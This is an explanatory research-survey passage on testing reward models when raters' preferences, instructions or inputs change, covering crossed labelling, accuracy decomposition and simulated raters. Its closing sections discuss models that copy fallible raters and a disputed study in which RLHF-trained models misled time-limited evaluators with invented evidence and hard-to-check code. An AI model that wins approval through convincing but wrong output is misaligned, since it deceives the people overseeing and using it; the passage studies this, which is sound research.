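This training reduced the typical error of a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma from about 35 percentage points to 28. Some of the remaining error comes from the target, which is an average of only ten votes. The votes came from Google's Gemini playing randomly chosen characters, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the method would predict real people's disagreements.

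A predicted split still describes one population, so a prediction that is perfect for the original raters can be wrong once the mix of raters changes. A developer could use the prediction to choose which pairs to show new raters, since a change in the mix is likely to matter on pairs that already divide people. But people unlike any of the original raters can also prefer the other response in a pair on which the original raters all agreed.

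### Learning each user's preferences

A personalised reward model tries to infer the missing context from a user's own choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, describe the usual design, which combines parameters shared by everyone with a small set for each user. In a simple version, the score is

*r*(user, response) = *u* · φ(response),

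where φ(response) is a list of the response's features and *u* is a list of weights for that user. If one feature measured length, a user who likes short summaries would have a negative weight on it. The developer learns φ from many users and then estimates *u* for a new user from a few of that user's choices.

This approach can adapt to a preference shift without retraining the whole model, but it still needs labels from the new user. It also assumes that the features learned from earlier users cover what the new user cares about. According to *P-GenRM*, which proposes a personalised model that infers a persona for each user, existing models generalise poorly to new users who have given little feedback.

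Rezk and colleagues compared several personalised methods with a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. On a version of the Reddit summaries in which each user had one of two simple styles of preference, the best personalised method predicted new users' choices with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the single model. On PRISM, where preferences are more varied and each new user had supplied only about 15 comparisons, the single model was more accurate. It scored 64.5% on the full test set, and the personalised methods scored between 49.1% and 62.7%.

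They also asked whether an accurate reward model leads to better responses. Training a separate language model for every user would cost too much, so they used the reward model to guide a shared one as it wrote. At each step, the system chose the next token with the highest value of

log π(token) + λ × *r*(user, token),

where π is the language model's probability for that token and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Before generating anything, they checked whether this combined score ranked users' preferred responses above the rejected ones. On the Reddit summaries, the correlation between a method's reward accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score was between 0.08 and 0.31, on a scale where 1 means that both put the methods in the same order.

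To test the writing itself, they used researchers' abstracts and their original titles. The table shows results for a language model with seven billion parameters. Title overlap measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one. LoRE and LoRE-Alt are two ways of training the same personalised design.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Title overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
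| Single reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| User's past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A 19-point difference in reward accuracy had no effect on the titles. Skipping the reward model and giving the language model some of the user's earlier titles as examples worked best, but only for models with at least three billion parameters.

The single reward model also rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the guidance barely improved overlap. A developer relying on those ratings would have thought the guidance worked almost perfectly.

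The title test measures personal preference rather weakly. The losing title in each pair belonged to a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could often choose correctly by checking which title fitted the abstract, without any information about the author's taste. This may explain why the single model did so well. The guidance method may also be at fault, because it requires scores for individual tokens from models that mostly learned to score whole responses. But Rezk and colleagues note that a reward model designed to score tokens had the same problem.

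Ma and colleagues are more optimistic and describe accuracy on their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how well a reward model guides a language model, but their evidence is thin. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.26 when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it was used for reinforcement learning. With only six models, these correlations could easily arise by chance.

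*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) provides better evidence that personalised scores can help. It compared a personalised model with four general reward models, each choosing from up to 64 complete responses. The personalised model's choices were closest to the reference texts on all nine datasets. On some datasets, the general models' choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. Choosing among complete responses avoids scoring unfinished text, which may be why personalisation helped more here. But Rezk and colleagues had ruled out this method because generating that many responses for each request is too slow.

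## Which experiments can separate a change in preferences from a change in inputs?

The most direct method is crossed labelling, in which two groups of raters judge the same pairs of responses to the same prompts, so a difference between their labels can't come from the inputs. Researchers more often test a reward model on a second dataset, but this usually changes both the inputs and the preferences (a compound shift), so a drop in accuracy could come from either or both.

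### What a test on another dataset measures

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the training pairs with the original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and a larger reward model, the student, learned from those labels. They used Llama models of one and eight billion parameters and Qwen models of 1.7 and eight billion. They tested each model on its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category.

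Students often beat their teachers on the dataset the students were trained on, but the size of that gain did not reliably predict the gain on other datasets. The Llama student trained on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF beat its teacher by 3.1 points there but only tied with it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. With ordinary training, students still scored higher than their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets. The larger problem was low accuracy on those datasets. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, scored 75.7% there and 54.4% on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

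Le and colleagues also trained the larger models on the original labels, and the drop remained, so the teachers' mistakes were not the main cause. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of these Llama models on the helpfulness datasets.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
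| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Across both categories and both model families, a model trained on another dataset's original labels scored 5.22 points lower, on average, than one trained on the test dataset's own labels. Learning from a teacher's labels lowered the score by another 1.15 points with ordinary training, but by only 0.23 points with a method that Le and colleagues propose, which penalises the student when its internal representations of a response drift from those of the original language model.

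Each model in the table did best on the labels it was trained to predict. This could be because the three sets of raters had different preferences, but the inputs also differ greatly, and the labels come from different procedures. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and the preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. Anthropic's raters picked one of two responses, several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair, and GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback responses on several criteria.

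Le and colleagues call this "preference shift" in their title, but in their limitations section they more accurately describe a compound shift and acknowledge that their experiments do not separate its causes. For example, the larger Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small teacher did, and neither the original labels nor any setting of the new method fixed this. They suggest a mismatch in preferences, but responses that are seven times shorter could also explain the result.

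A compound shift can hide a change in the labelling rule. The Llama model trained on RAIL's original labels scored 91.1% on RAIL and 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, although the two datasets define a better response differently. A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored only 89.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The PKU pairs may be easy enough to more than offset any difference in the rule. Averaging the results separately for helpfulness and harmlessness gives gaps of 8.4 and 2.0 points, but this doesn't show that people agree more about harm than about help, because the harmlessness pairs may be easier to transfer to.

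### Dividing the drop with existing labels

Cai and colleagues propose a way to divide such a drop using only the labels each setting already has. Their method compares the two labelling rules on inputs that are common in both settings. It requires four accuracies, shown here with invented figures.

| Inputs | Labelling rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 75% |
| Shared | Old | 72% |
| Shared | New | 66% |
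| New | New | 62% |

The total drop of 13 points is the sum of the three steps down the table. Moving from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old rule accounts for 3 points. Changing the rule while keeping the shared inputs accounts for 6, and this is the only step that measures a change in preferences. Moving from the shared inputs to the new ones under the new rule accounts for the remaining 4.

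If an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in the old setting and *q*(*x*) in the new one, Cai and colleagues define its probability among the shared inputs as proportional to

*p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

The invented distribution gives an input high density only when the input is reasonably common in both settings. Researchers can't collect data from this distribution, so they reweight the data they have. They train a classifier to predict which setting an input came from, using equal numbers from each setting or correcting for the imbalance. The weight of an old input is the classifier's probability that it is new, and the weight of a new input is the probability that it is old. Inputs that the classifier can't place therefore get much more weight than inputs it places correctly with confidence.

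The researchers tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. In their employment example, they deliberately left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia. The method correctly attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a changed link between the inputs and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

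In another experiment, a model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, then tested on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included other ages but overrepresented young people, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

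Preference data are harder to divide this way because text datasets are often easy to tell apart. A classifier could probably separate HelpSteer3 from Anthropic Helpful almost perfectly by length alone. Suppose it gives 990 of 1,000 old pairs a 0.1% chance of being new, and the other ten a 50% chance. Those ten pairs then carry 83% of the total weight. Statisticians measure the loss of information by an effective sample size,

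(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which here is about 14. An accuracy of 70% estimated from 14 pairs has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 12 percentage points. A preference shift that cost the reward model 5 points would be impossible to see.

A developer could increase overlap by describing each pair with a few features, such as topic and length, instead of the full text. Cai and colleagues' method allows this, but the middle step could then misclassify a cue shift as a change in preferences, because the features omit most of the text.

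Their study of satellite images shows how much the explanation for a drop in accuracy depends on the choice of features. They compared ordinary training with a method that makes a neural network's features for old and new images hard to tell apart. With that method, less of the drop in accuracy from old to new images came from a change in the features, and more came from a change in the link between features and labels. Accuracy on new images did not improve.

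### Crossed labelling

Crossed labelling does not require overlap. Suppose group A supplied the labels that trained a reward model, and group B represents its new users. The developer gathers some pairs like those in the training data and some from the new setting, and both groups label all of them. The reward model scores every pair once, and the developer compares its choices with each group's labels.

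The reward model must not have trained on the old pairs, since it may have memorised the pairs it trained on. Group A should label the old pairs again now, because differences between A's labels from two years ago and B's from today could reflect the passage of time or a redesigned labelling page. Both groups need the same instructions, unless the developer wants to study a change in instructions.

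Here are invented results for one reward model.

| Pairs | Accuracy by A's labels | Accuracy by B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 75% | 69.8% |
| New | 70% | 62% |

On the old pairs, groups A and B disagree 20% of the time. The model's predictions match A's labels on 63% of those pairs and B's on the other 37%, so switching from A's labels to B's lowers accuracy by 20% × (63% − 37%) = 5.2 points.

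The reward model was 75% accurate under its original conditions and is 62% accurate for the new users on the new pairs. This fall of 13 points has three parts:

- **Inputs:** 5 points, the fall from 75% to 70% when only the pairs change.
- **Preferences:** 5.2 points, the fall from 75% to 69.8% when only the raters change.
- **Interaction:** 2.8 points, the extra loss when both change.

Changing the raters lowers accuracy by 8 points on the new pairs but only 5.2 on the old, and this difference is the interaction. The 8-point drop would occur if, for example, the groups disagreed on 25% of the new pairs and the model's choice matched A's on 66% of those. A large interaction is a reason to collect B's labels on new pairs rather than old ones.

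Testing on another dataset would have given the developer only the 75% and the 62%. A fixed-label test would have given the 75% and the 70%, and the developer might have concluded that the model lost 5 points in the new setting.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides a fall in performance into two parts by changing the inputs first and the rule second. In this example, its formula would attribute 5 points to inputs and 8 to preferences. Changing the preferences first would attribute 7.8 points to inputs and 5.2 to preferences. Neither order is more correct, so reporting the interaction separately is clearer.

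Singh and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a large loss among a few people. In their example, an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, but accuracy might drop seriously for some patients. Similarly, a 5.2-point preference effect could come from a 24-point fall on the 30% of pairs in which the user asks for personal advice and a rise of about 3 points on the rest. The developer would then need new labels mainly for advice.

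Searching many subgroups after the fact will usually turn up a bad one by chance. Singh and colleagues have an expert choose in advance the smallest subgroup that matters and the largest acceptable drop in performance. They test whether changed inputs push any subgroup at least that large past the limit, and run a separate test for changed outcomes. If either test finds a problem, a second stage looks for a few variables that could explain it. The method keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small sample can leave many possible explanations.

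### How many pairs the comparison needs

Having both groups label the same pairs also makes the estimate more precise. On each old pair, the difference in the model's accuracy is 1 if it agrees only with A, −1 if it agrees only with B, and 0 if the groups agree with each other. In the example, these happen 12.6%, 7.4% and 80% of the time, so the average is 0.052. With 1,000 old pairs, the standard error is

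√( (0.20 − 0.052²) / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

If each group labelled its own random sample of 1,000 old pairs, it would be

√( (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.698 × 0.302) / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

With 2,000 labels in either design, the 95% range for the preference effect is 2.4 to 8.0 points if both groups label the same pairs and 1.3 to 9.1 points if they label separate samples. Separate samples would need about twice as many labels for the same precision, because one group might by chance receive pairs that are easier for the model.

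The effect of inputs is harder to estimate precisely because the old and new pairs are necessarily different. With 1,000 of each, the 5-point effect has a standard error of 2.0 points. The interaction is even harder to estimate, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Its 95% range is −1.3 to 6.9, so the developer couldn't tell whether it existed. For an interaction of this size, the developer would need more than 2,000 pairs of each kind before the range excluded zero.

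These calculations treat all labels as independent. If five people supply most of group B's labels, the results describe those five people much better than they describe the group, no matter how many pairs the five judge.

### Separating a new rule from noisy labels

Two random samples of raters from the same population will also disagree on some pairs. To find out how much, the developer can collect two labels for each pair from each group, using different raters chosen at random. If a share *p*_A of group A prefers the first response in a pair, and a share *p*_B of group B does, then

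disagreement between groups − average disagreement within groups = (*p*_A − *p*_B)².

In the beach date example, 73% of the original raters and 30% of the new ones preferred the longer summary. A rater from the original group and a rater from the new one would disagree 59% of the time. Two raters from the same group would disagree 39% of the time in the original group and 42% in the new one, an average of 41%. Disagreement is therefore 18 points higher between groups than within them, which is the square of the 43-point gap in preference, up to rounding. Averaged over many pairs, this difference is zero only if the two groups follow the same labelling rule.

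Noise is less of a problem when comparing accuracies. If two groups have the same favourites and are equally inconsistent, the reward model's expected accuracy is the same on either group's labels, however often those labels differ. The noise only makes the estimated difference in accuracy less precise. If the labels differ on 32% of 1,000 pairs, for example, the standard error of that difference is 1.8 percentage points.

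The exception is when one group's labels are noisier than the other's. Suppose group B has the same preferences as group A, but careless mistakes flip 20% of its labels. A model that agrees with 75% of A's labels will agree with 65% of B's. The labelling rule has changed, since it includes the probability of error, but retraining on B's labels would make the model worse at predicting what people in either group want. Having several raters from each group label the same comparisons would reveal this, because raters in group B would disagree with each other more often than those in group A.

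Two labels per pair are enough for these averages, but identifying the individual pairs on which the groups disagree takes many more. Li and colleagues show that the variance of an estimated preference is inversely proportional to the number of labels. If both groups are evenly split on a pair and ten people from each group judge it, the difference between the groups' estimated preferences still has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

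Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using 50,000 labels to train a model to predict how raters split. One gave ten labels to each of 5,000 prompts, and the other gave one label to each of 50,000. Their Gemma model's typical error was about 31 percentage points with ten labels per prompt and 28 with one. The two versions also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading out the labels. Still, a developer who only needs an average will usually learn more from labeling additional pairs than from adding a third or fourth label to the same ones.

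When language models do the labelling, having several of them repeat the work gives a similar baseline. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt its preference pairs for responses to legal questions from the judgements of several language models, using the same procedure each time. The winner stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%, while the rest presumably became ties or dropped out. If new instructions reversed 10% of the winners, the change would be hard to dismiss as noise. The reversal rate may be low largely because the procedure derives each preference from narrower judgements, such as whether the retrieved documents support the answer. Judgements of general helpfulness would probably vary more.

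### Reward models trained on different raters

A developer can also train a separate reward model on each group's labels and test both on the same pairs. If the groups' labels differ only by noise, the model trained on B's labels should predict A's labels about as well as the model trained on A's. If the model trained on A's labels does better, the groups may differ in a consistent way that a reward model can learn.

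*TIGER* (2026), which describes a system that generates research ideas to suit an individual researcher's taste, uses this design. It trained a separate reward model for each researcher on rated ideas from 320 queries, then had every model score the same ideas from 80 further queries. For each researcher, it compared the model trained on their own ratings with models trained on other researchers' ratings.

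The same test showed clear differences when the raters were language models. On ratings from Haiku, an Anthropic model, the reward model trained on Haiku's ratings was 9.03 percentage points more accurate than one trained on ratings from another rater, Terra (95% confidence interval 5.58 to 12.52). On ratings from Google's Gemini, the reward model trained on Gemini's ratings was 8.35 points more accurate than the one trained on Terra's (5.63 to 11.15). Changed inputs can't explain these gaps because the ideas and queries were the same in each comparison.

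Noisier training labels could also produce a gap in accuracy. If Terra's ratings were less consistent, a reward model trained on them would do worse on everyone's labels. A developer can rule this out by training a model on each group's labels and testing both models on both groups. Suppose group A's model is 74% accurate on A's labels and 66% on B's, while group B's model is 70% accurate on B's labels and 65% on A's. A's model is 9 points more accurate than B's on A's labels, and B's model is 4 points more accurate than A's on B's labels. Noise in one group's labels can't explain both differences. If A's model were also more accurate on B's labels, the developer should suspect that B's labels were of lower quality.

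*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes close to this design. It fine-tuned reward models on PRISM preferences from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, and tested them on preferences specific to each country. But people in PRISM held their own conversations, so the countries' labels cover different prompts and responses. A reward model that does better on Chilean preferences after training on Chilean data may have learned what Chileans like, what they talk about, or both.

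The paper also uses a general reward model to help select country-specific preferences. This is a sensible way to find possible disagreements, but a general model can also fail on a pair because the pair is difficult. Having people from other countries judge the selected pairs would show which ones divide the countries. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset would be a useful starting point, since it already includes many responses that several people judged.

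### Changing only the instructions

Crossed labelling can test a change in instructions as well as a change in raters. A developer who plans to revise the labelling guide can randomly give half of a pool of raters the old guide and the other half the new one, then have both halves label the same pairs. Because the assignment is random, the two halves' tastes differ only by chance. The drop in the reward model's accuracy between the old-guide labels and the new-guide labels then measures the effect of the revision.

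Having the same people judge every pair under both guides would remove the remaining differences between the halves. However, people may remember and repeat their earlier choices, or keep applying the old guide out of habit. If the developer uses this approach anyway, half of the raters should start with the new guide and half with the old one, and they should all wait some days before switching.

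Companies often change raters and instructions at the same time, for example when they move a project to a new contractor. Separating the two effects requires four sets of labels on the same pairs, one from each group of raters under each set of instructions. If switching instructions changes both groups' labels equally, the instructions are responsible for that change. Any difference between the groups under the same instructions comes from the raters.

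A language model can make this comparison easily because it can judge the same pairs under both guides without its parameters changing in between. The developer should also run the model twice with each guide, since its answers can vary between runs. The result will show how that model responds to the new wording, but human raters may respond differently.

### Simulated groups of raters

Simulated raters let a researcher change the labelling rule by a known amount. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, used them to test a method for training language models whose output should remain popular if preferences change. They took the first sentences of 8,000 IMDb film reviews and had a language model write eight continuations of each. Scoring rules stood in for three groups of raters, who preferred detailed, concise or balanced text. The score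 gap between two continuations determined each group's probability of preferring one to the other, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

For training, the three groups had equal influence. For testing, Ahmed and colleagues sampled 600 other mixtures within a certain distance of the equal one. If the groups' shares are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the distance is

Σ *w*_g × ln(3*w*_g),

which is zero when all the shares are one third. A maximum distance of 0.05 allows one group to supply just under half of the labels when the other two have equal shares. A maximum of 0.50 allows it to supply about 82%. The prompts and continuations never change, so this is a pure preference shift.

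The researchers compared their method with a standard one that assumes the equal mixture is correct. For each mixture, they checked which method's continuations the simulated raters would prefer on average. Across 25 combinations of settings, the new method won under at least 76.6% of the mixtures. In the setting with the least protection against changed preferences, it won under 98.6% of mixtures within a distance of 0.05 and 84.4% of those within 0.50.

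These percentages count a narrow win the same as a decisive one. The new method also won most often when the mixtures were close to the one used for training, so part of its advantage may be unrelated to changed preferences. The experiment tests the language models' choices rather than the accuracy of a reward model.

Applying the same idea to a reward model is simpler. If each test label comes from a randomly drawn rater, accuracy for any mixture is the weighted average of the accuracies for the groups:

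accuracy = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + *w*₃ × *a*₃.

Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate on labels from raters who like detail, 45% on labels from those who like concision and 70% on labels from those who like balance. Its accuracy on any mixture is the average of these three figures, weighted by each group's share of the labels. That gives 65% for an equal mixture and 60% if the concise group supplies half of the labels and the other two supply a quarter each, so the developer doesn't need to sample hundreds of mixtures. The same formula works for real groups, provided that they all label the same pairs.

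Ahmed and colleagues also tested a change of judge that they did not design. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts using one small model's preferences, then had three other language models judge the summaries of 1,000 posts. The judges preferred the new method's summaries to the standard method's in five of six comparisons, with win rates from 57.7% to 73.2%. The sixth was close to a tie, at 49.2%. These win rates alone don't measure how far each judge's preferences differed from the small model's. Having the small model and the judges label the same pairs of summaries would measure that.

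Simulated groups have more consistent preferences than real ones. A scoring rule that rewards brevity does so for every prompt, while a person who likes short film reviews may want long medical advice. Simulated groups are therefore a poor guide to how much real preferences will shift, but they are useful for checking an experiment before paying for labels. A developer can build in a preference effect of 5 points, add realistic noise, and run the planned analysis several hundred times. If the estimates are usually off by 4 points, the study needs more pairs.

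## What changes when raters cannot judge the responses?

Raters who can't tell which response is better still have to choose one. They may go by something that usually accompanies quality, such as how convincing a response sounds. On easy questions the convincing answer is generally the right one, but on hard questions it may not be. When it isn't, raters who go by it choose the wrong response, even though they are judging the same way they did on easy questions. A test that uses their labels can then rank the worse of two reward models first.

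### The convincing answer

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question, one correct and one wrong, and always choose the more convincing one. The correct answer is more convincing in every easy pair but in only 40% of hard pairs, so the raters choose the wrong answer in 60% of hard pairs.

| How often the raters choose | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The more convincing answer | 100% | 100% |
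| The correct answer | 100% | 40% |

The same labels can fit either a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on how we describe the raters' rule. If we say they choose the convincing answer, the shift is a covariate shift, because the pairs have become harder but the rule is the same. Saying they choose the correct answer makes it a concept shift, because a correct answer used to win every time and now usually loses.

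Now compare two reward models. One copies the raters and scores the convincing answer higher, while the other tracks correctness.

| Reward model | Easy pairs, by either verdict | Hard pairs, by rater verdicts | Hard pairs, by correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Tracks correctness | 100% | 40% | 100% |

A developer who tests on the raters' labels will choose the model that copies them, even though that model picks the wrong answer in 60% of hard pairs. The mistake is easy to overlook when hard pairs are rare. If they make up a fifth of the test, the model that tracks correctness scores 88% by the raters' labels, so it appears to be good but second best.

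Crossed labelling doesn't expose the problem if both groups of raters are equally unable to judge the responses. If both groups choose the convincing answer, they will agree on every pair, and the estimated preference effect will be zero.

### Why easy pairs cannot separate the two models

Suppose a reward model scores each response as

*r* = *a* × correct + *b* × convincing,

where each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. In an easy pair, the winner has both features and the loser has neither, so the gap between their scores is *a* + *b*. The Bradley–Terry penalty depends only on that gap, so the labels can determine the sum but not *a* and *b* separately. A model with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0 fits the easy pairs exactly as well as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4. When the correct answer is the less convincing one, its lead is *a* − *b*, which is 4 points for the first model and −4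 for the second. More easy pairs would not help, however many the developer collected.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same difficulty in an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show, and its developers train an added component to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, but only for simple scenes that they fully understand. The component might become what the paper calls a direct translator, which reports what the system's own model of the room implies, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in every training scene. They differ only when the diamond is gone but a complicated plan has left the camera still showing it.

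Mistakes in the training labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. The same is true of reward models. If a convincing wrong answer fools the raters in 2% of the supposedly easy pairs, a model that copies the raters still matches every label, and its average penalty can approach zero. A model that scores every correct answer higher by the same margin can't get its average penalty below about 0.10. Training would then favour the model that copies the raters, even though it does worse on hard pairs.

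Real reward models need not behave like either of these. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested rewarded jargon and vagueness more than human raters did, so they did not faithfully copy the raters' judgments. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found that reward models trained to judge whether responses followed instructions tended to score responses higher for resembling ordinary internet text. A model can therefore fit the easy labels by following a rule that neither the raters nor the developer intended.

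### When no pair appears in both settings

In the beach-date example, both groups of raters judged the same two summaries, so comparing their labels could show that the rule had changed. But if every training pair is easy and every test pair is hard, the two settings share no pairs on which to compare the rules.

Whatever rules the labels follow on easy and hard pairs, one can combine them into a single rule that applies the easy-pair rule to easy pairs and the hard-pair rule to hard pairs. This combined rule fits every label and never changes. But one can also claim that the old rule would have picked the correct answer on hard pairs too, so the rule must have changed. Both claims are consistent with the labels, because the old data contain no hard pairs.

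The developer could ask the original raters to judge the hard pairs, to see whether they choose different answers from the new raters. But this would not show whether labels on the hard pairs still record which answer is correct, as labels on the easy pairs did.

Cai and colleagues' method for dividing a drop in accuracy relies on shared inputs, so it has the same limit. When the reward model that tracks correctness is scored against the raters' labels, its accuracy falls from 100% on easy pairs to 40% on hard ones. How the method divides that drop depends entirely on how the researcher describes each pair.

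| Description of each pair | Drop due to inputs | Drop due to the labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is correct | 0 points | 60 points |
| Which answer is correct and which is convincing | 60 points | 0 points |
| The full text | Undefined | Undefined |

With the first description, easy and hard pairs look alike, assuming the correct answer appears first equally often in both, so the method attributes the drop to a change in the rule. With the second, the only shared pairs are those whose correct answer is also the convincing one. The raters label these as before, and the whole drop comes from pairs with a convincing wrong answer, which never occurred in training. With the full text, no pairs are shared, so the method cannot make a comparison.

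A researcher might reasonably assume that raters follow the rule "choose the convincing answer", because it is simpler than a rule that switches between easy and hard pairs. But the labels don't show which rule the raters follow. Determining whether the convincing answer is what the developer wants requires a standard of correctness defined separately from the labels.

### What could make a verdict correct?

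One candidate is the choice that raters would make if they were fully informed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give this idea a mathematical form. A rater cares about certain features of a response, and *R*_i is how much they value feature *i*. The response has the feature to degree λ_i, but the rater believes that it has it to degree ε_i. Then

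actual value = Σ λ_i × *R*_i, and apparent value = Σ ε_i × *R*_i.

Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which a rater may be able to read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. Suppose a rater values correctness at 5 points and clarity at 1.

| Proof | Correct? | Rater's belief that it is correct | Clear? | Actual value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
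| Polished | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Awkward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The rater chooses the polished proof by 3.5 points, but would choose the awkward one by 4 points if they could see which was correct. Their values are the same in both cases, and only their beliefs about the proofs differ. The standard of fully informed choice is based on what the rater cares about, so it can also cover taste. But nobody observes a fully informed choice, so the developer has to estimate it.

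Another candidate is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Christiano and colleagues mostly limit their questions to such facts. They argue that whether a camera shows what is in the room is an objective matter, and that people understand the question even when they can't answer it. The same is true of whether a program works or a source supports a claim. But the response that best fits the facts may not be the one an informed person prefers. Someone who shares their first poem may want encouragement even if they know it overstates the poem's merits.

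A third view is that some comparisons have no correct verdict because the rater forms a preference only when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues defend a limited version of this view, citing experiments in which people chose option A over option B but rated B higher, and others in which describing an outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" led to different choices. They also list signs of a real preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what people do and fits with related attitudes.

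Those signs help identify unstable annotations, but they can't replace a standard of correctness. Raters who always choose the more convincing proof could give the same answer next month and when the question is reworded, and still be wrong. Constructed preferences also complicate the fully informed standard, because if explaining a response shapes what a rater wants, two equally complete explanations might lead to different informed choices.

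The right standard depends on the question raters were asked. For proofs and programs, the factual standard fits naturally, and informed raters would nearly always agree with it. For personal advice, what informed raters would choose seems closer to what developers want. An unfamiliar moral question may have no correct verdict, in which case neither reward model in the example is more accurate.

### Evidence that raters err in the same direction

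Random mistakes matter less as a developer adds raters. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of 11 raters will choose it about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If a convincing wrong answer lowers each rater's chance to 40%, those figures fall to 25% and 2%, so adding raters makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

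Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured such mistakes directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers checked the evaluators' decisions against the answers of people who had read the passages without a time limit, and against a full set of tests for each program.

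The researchers compared evaluators' judgments of the models' output before and after RLHF. Evaluators approved more of the output after RLHF, although its correctness hardly improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong output approved before | Wrong output approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
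| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the output after training. This is worse than random guessing, so their errors were not just noise. They also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

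After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to fault. Their arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence more believable. One evaluator cited a made-up statistic as the reason for agreeing. Incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, and their tangled structure made it harder to find the error by reading the code.

Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can produce this effect without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that conclusion. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the passage. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only score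 how an argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with general chat preferences, using a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but that pattern did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

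The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about raters less. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Flaws in how a model was trained also don't change whether people approved its wrong answers. A reward model that never sees the passage closely resembles the copying model in the example, because it can score the argument only on how persuasive it is.

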